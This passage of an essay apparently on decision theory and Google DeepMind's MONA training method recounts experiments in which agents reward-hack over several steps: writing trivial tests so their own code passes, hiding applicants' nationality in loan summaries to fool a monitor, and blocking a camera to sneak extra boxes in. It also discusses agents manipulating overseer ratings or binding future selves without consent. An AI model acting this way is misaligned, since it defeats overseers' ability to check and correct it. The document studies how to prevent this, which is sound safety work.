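But Hugh may not have thought about blackmail until the threat arrived. Committing now can help him the next time, but the blackmailer made this threat after predicting how an uncommitted Hugh would respond. The commitment post treats this as a negligible problem for people, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough from before they committed. That may not be true of an overseer. Suppose an outsider copies Arthur in March, along with its model of Hugh, and Hugh makes the great commitment in June. If the outsider relies on the March copy, it will still predict that Hugh will give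 in.

The digit of pi is harder still, because an Arthur that always knew the digit had no earlier moment to commit. Wei Dai commented on the follow-up post that being updateless about ordinary facts fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist, because you then have no reason to stop caring about the ones you don't see. For a mathematical fact, the corresponding view would be that impossible worlds exist, which seemed senseless to him. The author asked whether recognising a mathematical fact could count as one more experience, so that the same reasoning would cover both kinds of fact. Dai is unsure what view of reality would fit, and thinks progress in decision theory has largely stalled.

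### Whether the proposal concedes too much

Dai also objected to the commitment post itself. He thought it gave up the argument over what "rational" means to make some recommendations easier to accept. He cared more about the argument, partly because he had little idea what the concrete recommendations were. He didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational before anyone had ruled out a better account, on which people always do what is rational.

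The author replied that starting with smaller claims can make the deeper ones easier to discuss later, and suggested that rationality might have two sides, one about decisions and one about commitments. Dai worried that winning people over this way would leave them with different concepts that would be hard to reconcile later. He asked whether the author had tried the approach in conversation, and the author had not.

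Commitment theory isn't the author's final view either. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces the series, calls it the starting point for a discussion and says the full theory makes sense only with metaphysical commitments.

The disagreement matters for Hugh because Arthur predicts the rating he would give after considering an action at length, so he has to remain loyal to his past self after that reflection. If he believes paying Omega is irrational, he has a reason to keep looking for exceptions, and Arthur will refuse to pay if it expects him to find one. If he believes paying is rational, further thought is less likely to change his rating. But that belief may depend on a view about other branches of reality, or about being an abstract computation, which he could also come to doubt.

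## What trained agents do when each step is rated separately

Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained agents by a rule similar to the one in Arthur's example. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares their method, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high total. The team wanted to stop agents from learning bad plans that humans might not detect, so the experiments mostly show how step-by-step ratings keep an agent from starting a plan. They also show what an agent needs to finish one.

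### The training rule

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it. At step i, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_i(a) + E[r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + … + r_T]

Here r_i is the reward at step i and T is the last step. Some versions discount later rewards. If step five earns a large reward, training also reinforces the earlier steps that made it possible, even if nobody understands why they helped.

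Under MONA, the agent learns to maximise

r_i^I(a) + r_i^A(a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's rating of how much the action improves later prospects. In practice, the team cut each attempt into single steps and trained the agent as if the attempt ended after each one, so a reward at step five reinforces only step five.

The overseer has to rate the action without seeing its result. They may think about it for weeks, hire researchers or ask the agent to explain itself. But if they base the rating on the result, later rewards reinforce earlier steps again.

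The unwanted plans in these experiments are cases of multi-step reward hacking. The agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and no single step is enough to do so.

### A programmer that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a small programming problem and writes ten tests for it, each with an input and the expected output. It then writes a program to solve the problem. A fixed copy of the same model rates the tests for validity and correctness, and the program scores up to 1 depending on how many of these tests it passes. The rating of the tests counts a tenth as much as the program's score.

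The agent can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial. If the task is to count something in a list, for example, every test might use an empty list, and a program that always returns 0 would pass them all.

Suppose thorough tests get a quality rating of 0.9 and the agent's program then passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals for both steps:

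- thorough tests: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.69
- trivial tests: 0.1 × 0.8 + 1 = 1.08

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the agent learns to write thorough tests because its choice depends only on the ratings for that step, which are 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones.

The real agents followed this pattern. Those trained in the ordinary way scored well on their own easy tests but badly on better, held-back tests. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the held-back ones. The paper's training curves show this across ten runs of each method, and the team checked that both kinds of agent had tried the cheating strategy during training.

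In my example the thorough tests win by only 0.01, and the real result may also have depended on the rater slightly preferring thorough tests. In his interview with Filan, Lindner said that the rater was told to judge correctness but probably also favoured fuller tests. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. In that version, trivial and thorough tests would score the same, so MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner doubts that the agent would drift towards trivial tests, but Filan pointed out that they are the shortest and simplest to write.

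Both methods used the same rater, so the comparison shows that removing the later reward caused the difference in results. It also shows that the overseer has to recognize at least some of the value of good preparation. The setup was somewhat artificial, because Gemini was already so good at these problems that the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this affected the training in subtle ways.

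MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. Some agents wrote programs that just listed the right answer to each test, and the team discouraged this by penalizing long programs.

### A loan officer with a hidden code

In the second experiment, the same language model decides on invented loan applications. The team built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicts the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses gives the right answer only 70% of the time. The agent first summarises the application, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A fixed copy of the model rates each summary and penalises any hint of nationality. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the best average score without using nationality is

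0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Agents trained in the ordinary way learned the unwanted plan, which is to hide the nationality in the summary and then use it in the decision. They scored almost perfectly, and the monitor's penalties averaged less than 0.002 out of a possible 1. In one case, the agent's summary described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent instead emphasised how little income she had left after expenses.

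The MONA agents scored about 0.4. Changing the nationality on the applications left their score about the same but greatly lowered the ordinary agents' score. MONA lowered accuracy, measured against the data, by about 30 percentage points. The team had wanted to give up this accuracy for the sake of fairness.

The monitor's ratings depended only on nationality, so the MONA agents got no credit for including income and expenses. They must still have passed on useful information to reach 0.4, probably because their instructions asked for the relevant facts and the model could already write a decent summary. An agent trained one step at a time can therefore still prepare for a later step, even when its ratings don't reward it for doing so.

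### A robot that can block the camera

The last experiment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent on a 4×4 grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the agent's reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The game lasts at most 50 steps, so a second box always adds more reward than the extra steps subtract.

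The approval ratings came from a calculation. The team worked out the best policy for an agent that wants exactly one box in the hole, then rated each action by how well that policy would do afterwards. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final results from the data the team released, along with a small experiment of his own:

| Training | Cheats | Behaves as intended |
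|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated ratings | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned ratings (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from the released data, so they are not an independent replication. Farquhar and colleagues plotted the best of three trials for each method, and in one of the three ordinary trials the agent never learned to cheat.

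For the third row, Heath replaced the calculated ratings with two small models that predicted whether a step belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating. The rating was the difference between their predictions. This case matters because any large system would need a learned substitute for its overseer. But Heath's agent trained for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. He notes that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, so the zero is weak evidence that learned ratings are safe.

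The DeepMind team also started one set of agents with a policy that always cheated. MONA training removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes which actions training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

### Where the foresight comes from

Agents trained by either method can end up acting with the future in mind. In a blog post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight that comes from optimization, when later rewards reinforce earlier steps, from foresight that comes from the reward itself, when the overseer rates a step highly because it looks useful for later. MONA keeps only the second kind. The agent may already have habits of planning ahead, but under MONA it learns to prepare for a later step only if the overseer values the preparation.

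This also affects how an agent treats its overseer. An agent trained in the ordinary way to maximise the sum of Hugh's ratings over a whole project would have an incentive in spring to influence his summer rating, for example by making the old computer system hard to restore so that he rates the move highly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no such incentive, because its training objective for the current step doesn't include later ratings, though it can still gain by making the current step look better than it is. But the same objective also gives it no incentive in spring to protect a good plan from Hugh's change of mind.

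People may have a similar safeguard. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes describes a man who admires someone for their honesty and takes pride in being honest himself. A clever lie could later win him that person's approval, but he imagines that they would be appalled by the plan now, which gives him a reason to reject it. In the comments, Byrnes adds that people sometimes act on such pride even when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it. Byrnes's example concerns honesty, but pride in finishing what one starts could likewise carry someone through a plan that others had turned against. An agent with that motive would no longer be following Hugh's summer rating.

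### What the agent expects to do next

In a related short-sighted design, the agent ignores any influence its action might have on the decisions of other agents, including its own later self. In a discussion of this design, one reader pointed out that if the agent expects to do nothing after the present moment, it won't begin a plan of several steps, because the first step is useless alone. If it expects to keep making decisions as it does now, it will take the first step and count on itself to take the next.

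The reader worried that the first kind of agent would be too limited, since it wouldn't even gather information or think a problem through. One of the designers agreed that the choice of expectation mattered in this case and said he didn't know how to settle it. Another reader noticed that an agent treating its later decisions as fixed might delete itself to free up disk space, because it would assume that its future self would carry on regardless.

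A MONA agent doesn't need to predict its later steps, because the overseer's rating already includes an expectation about them. But if engineers let the agent optimise over several steps at once, the value of its current action depends on what it will do next, and training teaches it to choose that next action by looking further ahead still. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally made the agent both more capable and more likely to cheat. When the ratings were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise it did well without cheating over a range of horizons. It could also have a longer horizon without cheating when it needed two or three boxes to block the camera.

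Looking slightly further ahead can make an agent do worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that considers only its immediate reward earns 91, the best possible total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes another path and earns −91.

The blog post also says that MONA offers no guarantee. An agent might work out its own long-term goals and take a single step that commits its later selves to them. This would be a binding arrangement like the one Hugh might make in spring, but the agent would make it for its own ends and without asking him. MONA training doesn't encourage this, but an agent could have picked up the tendency in some other way.

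### Whose future the rating assumes

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways an overseer could judge what will follow a step when rating it. Hugh could imagine finishing the job himself, which they consider one of the safest options but also the most restrictive. He could estimate how useful the step is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it would do, which is how they describe the ratings in their main experiments. He could also ask a stronger forecaster, finish the job himself in a simulation, or let the agent finish it there. If he waits for the real result and rates the step by that, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

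The options that rely more on outcomes can give more accurate ratings, but an agent can exploit them more easily. The team tested one in the loan experiment, where a fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary and the team used the result to rate the summary. The agent cheated again by learning to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which swayed the fixed copy even though nobody had trained that copy to read a code.

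It is safer for Hugh to imagine how he would continue the plan himself, and this can work well even if the agent will do something else. The paper proves that if the ratings measure exactly how well some fixed expert would do after each step, the MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. The agent could copy the expert at every step, so it departs from the expert's choice only for something that scores at least as well.

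The company's plan with the uncertain price illustrates the result. Suppose the expert would shut off the old part and then move to the new system at either price, a plan worth 61. The agent gets a rating of 61 for shutting off the old part and 0 for leaving it alone, so it shuts it off. If the price turns out to be high, the agent compares −30 for moving with −10 for restoring the old part, and restores it. The agent therefore follows the best plan, worth 67, even though the ratings were based on the expert's worse one.

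A pessimistic expert is less helpful. If the expert would restore the old part whatever the price, shutting it off is rated −10 and the agent never starts. The agent then earns 0, which is better than the expert's −10 but less than the 67 it could have earned. So a wrong guess about how a plan will continue doesn't necessarily ruin the plan, but it can stop the agent from starting a good one.

Filan raised a problem with overseers who forecast well but don't understand what they are forecasting. In an example he took from the researcher Richard Ngo, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer correctly expects the finished book to sell well but misses that it will be propaganda, and so gives the paragraph a high rating. An overseer would not have rewarded the propaganda if they had foreseen nothing, or if they had understood what the book would be. Lindner agreed that the danger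 lies between these two extremes, but thought such partial understanding was less likely than either.

This complicates the advice that Hugh should forecast his later ratings as accurately as he can. He can safely use what he knows about himself, such as his habit of balking when a downside is near. But if he has a powerful predictor make the forecast and rates the step by that forecast alone, he may reward plans that he would reject if he understood them.

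### Good plans that nobody foresees

The rule that blocks bad plans also blocks a good one if the overseer can't see the point of its first step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The researchers say an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

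Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this may be too pessimistic. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, but they took it seriously. Filan thinks some of the openings that Go programs discovered are better examples, because people had to follow them for about ten moves to see why they worked. He suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a good amateur's judgement for the ratings, and measuring how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expects such a program could become much stronger than its overseer, because people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. He finds this when he reads students' research proposals.

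In computer tasks, a mistaken rating may do little harm if the next step can undo its effect. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues imagines an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu, then approves going back at the next step. The agent wastes a little time but still books the table. The commenter also recommends showing the overseer the immediate effect of each click, since this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. A mistake is much harder to correct when the first step shuts off part of a company's computer system.

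The DeepMind team accepts some loss of performance in exchange for plans that people can follow. They designed MONA for agents whose cheating people can no longer reliably detect or correct. In 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

### If the ratings change, or someone predicts the agent

All the ratings in these experiments came from a fixed source, either a language model or a calculated value. No overseer approved the first step of a plan and then judged the second by a different standard, as Hugh does when he refuses the move in summer.

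Suppose Hugh again halves the value of everything that isn't immediate and assumes he will follow through. The training rule suggests that a MONA agent would then start the replacement in spring and stop in summer. The result about experts doesn't apply here, because it requires one standard throughout.

More training wouldn't help either, because the summer refusal never affects what the agent learns about the spring step. The agent would keep starting replacements and abandoning them until Hugh changed his spring rating. An agent trained in the ordinary way on the undiscounted costs and benefits would learn to finish the replacement, since −1 − 6 + 10 = 3, but it would do so against Hugh's summer judgement.

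The experiments also contain no predictor like Omega, so the rewards never depend on what the agent would have done if a coin had landed the other way. In counterfactual mugging, paying after tails brings an immediate reward of −100. A MONA agent would therefore learn to pay only if the overseer's rating for paying exceeded the rating for refusing by more than 100.

A MONA agent wouldn't learn to pay from the $10,000, because it receives that money on heads, when it has nothing to pay. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem if each toss is a separate attempt, since a reward on heads reinforces only what the agent did in that attempt. A MONA agent could still learn to pay from an updateless Hugh, whose ratings after tails would favour paying by much more than 100.
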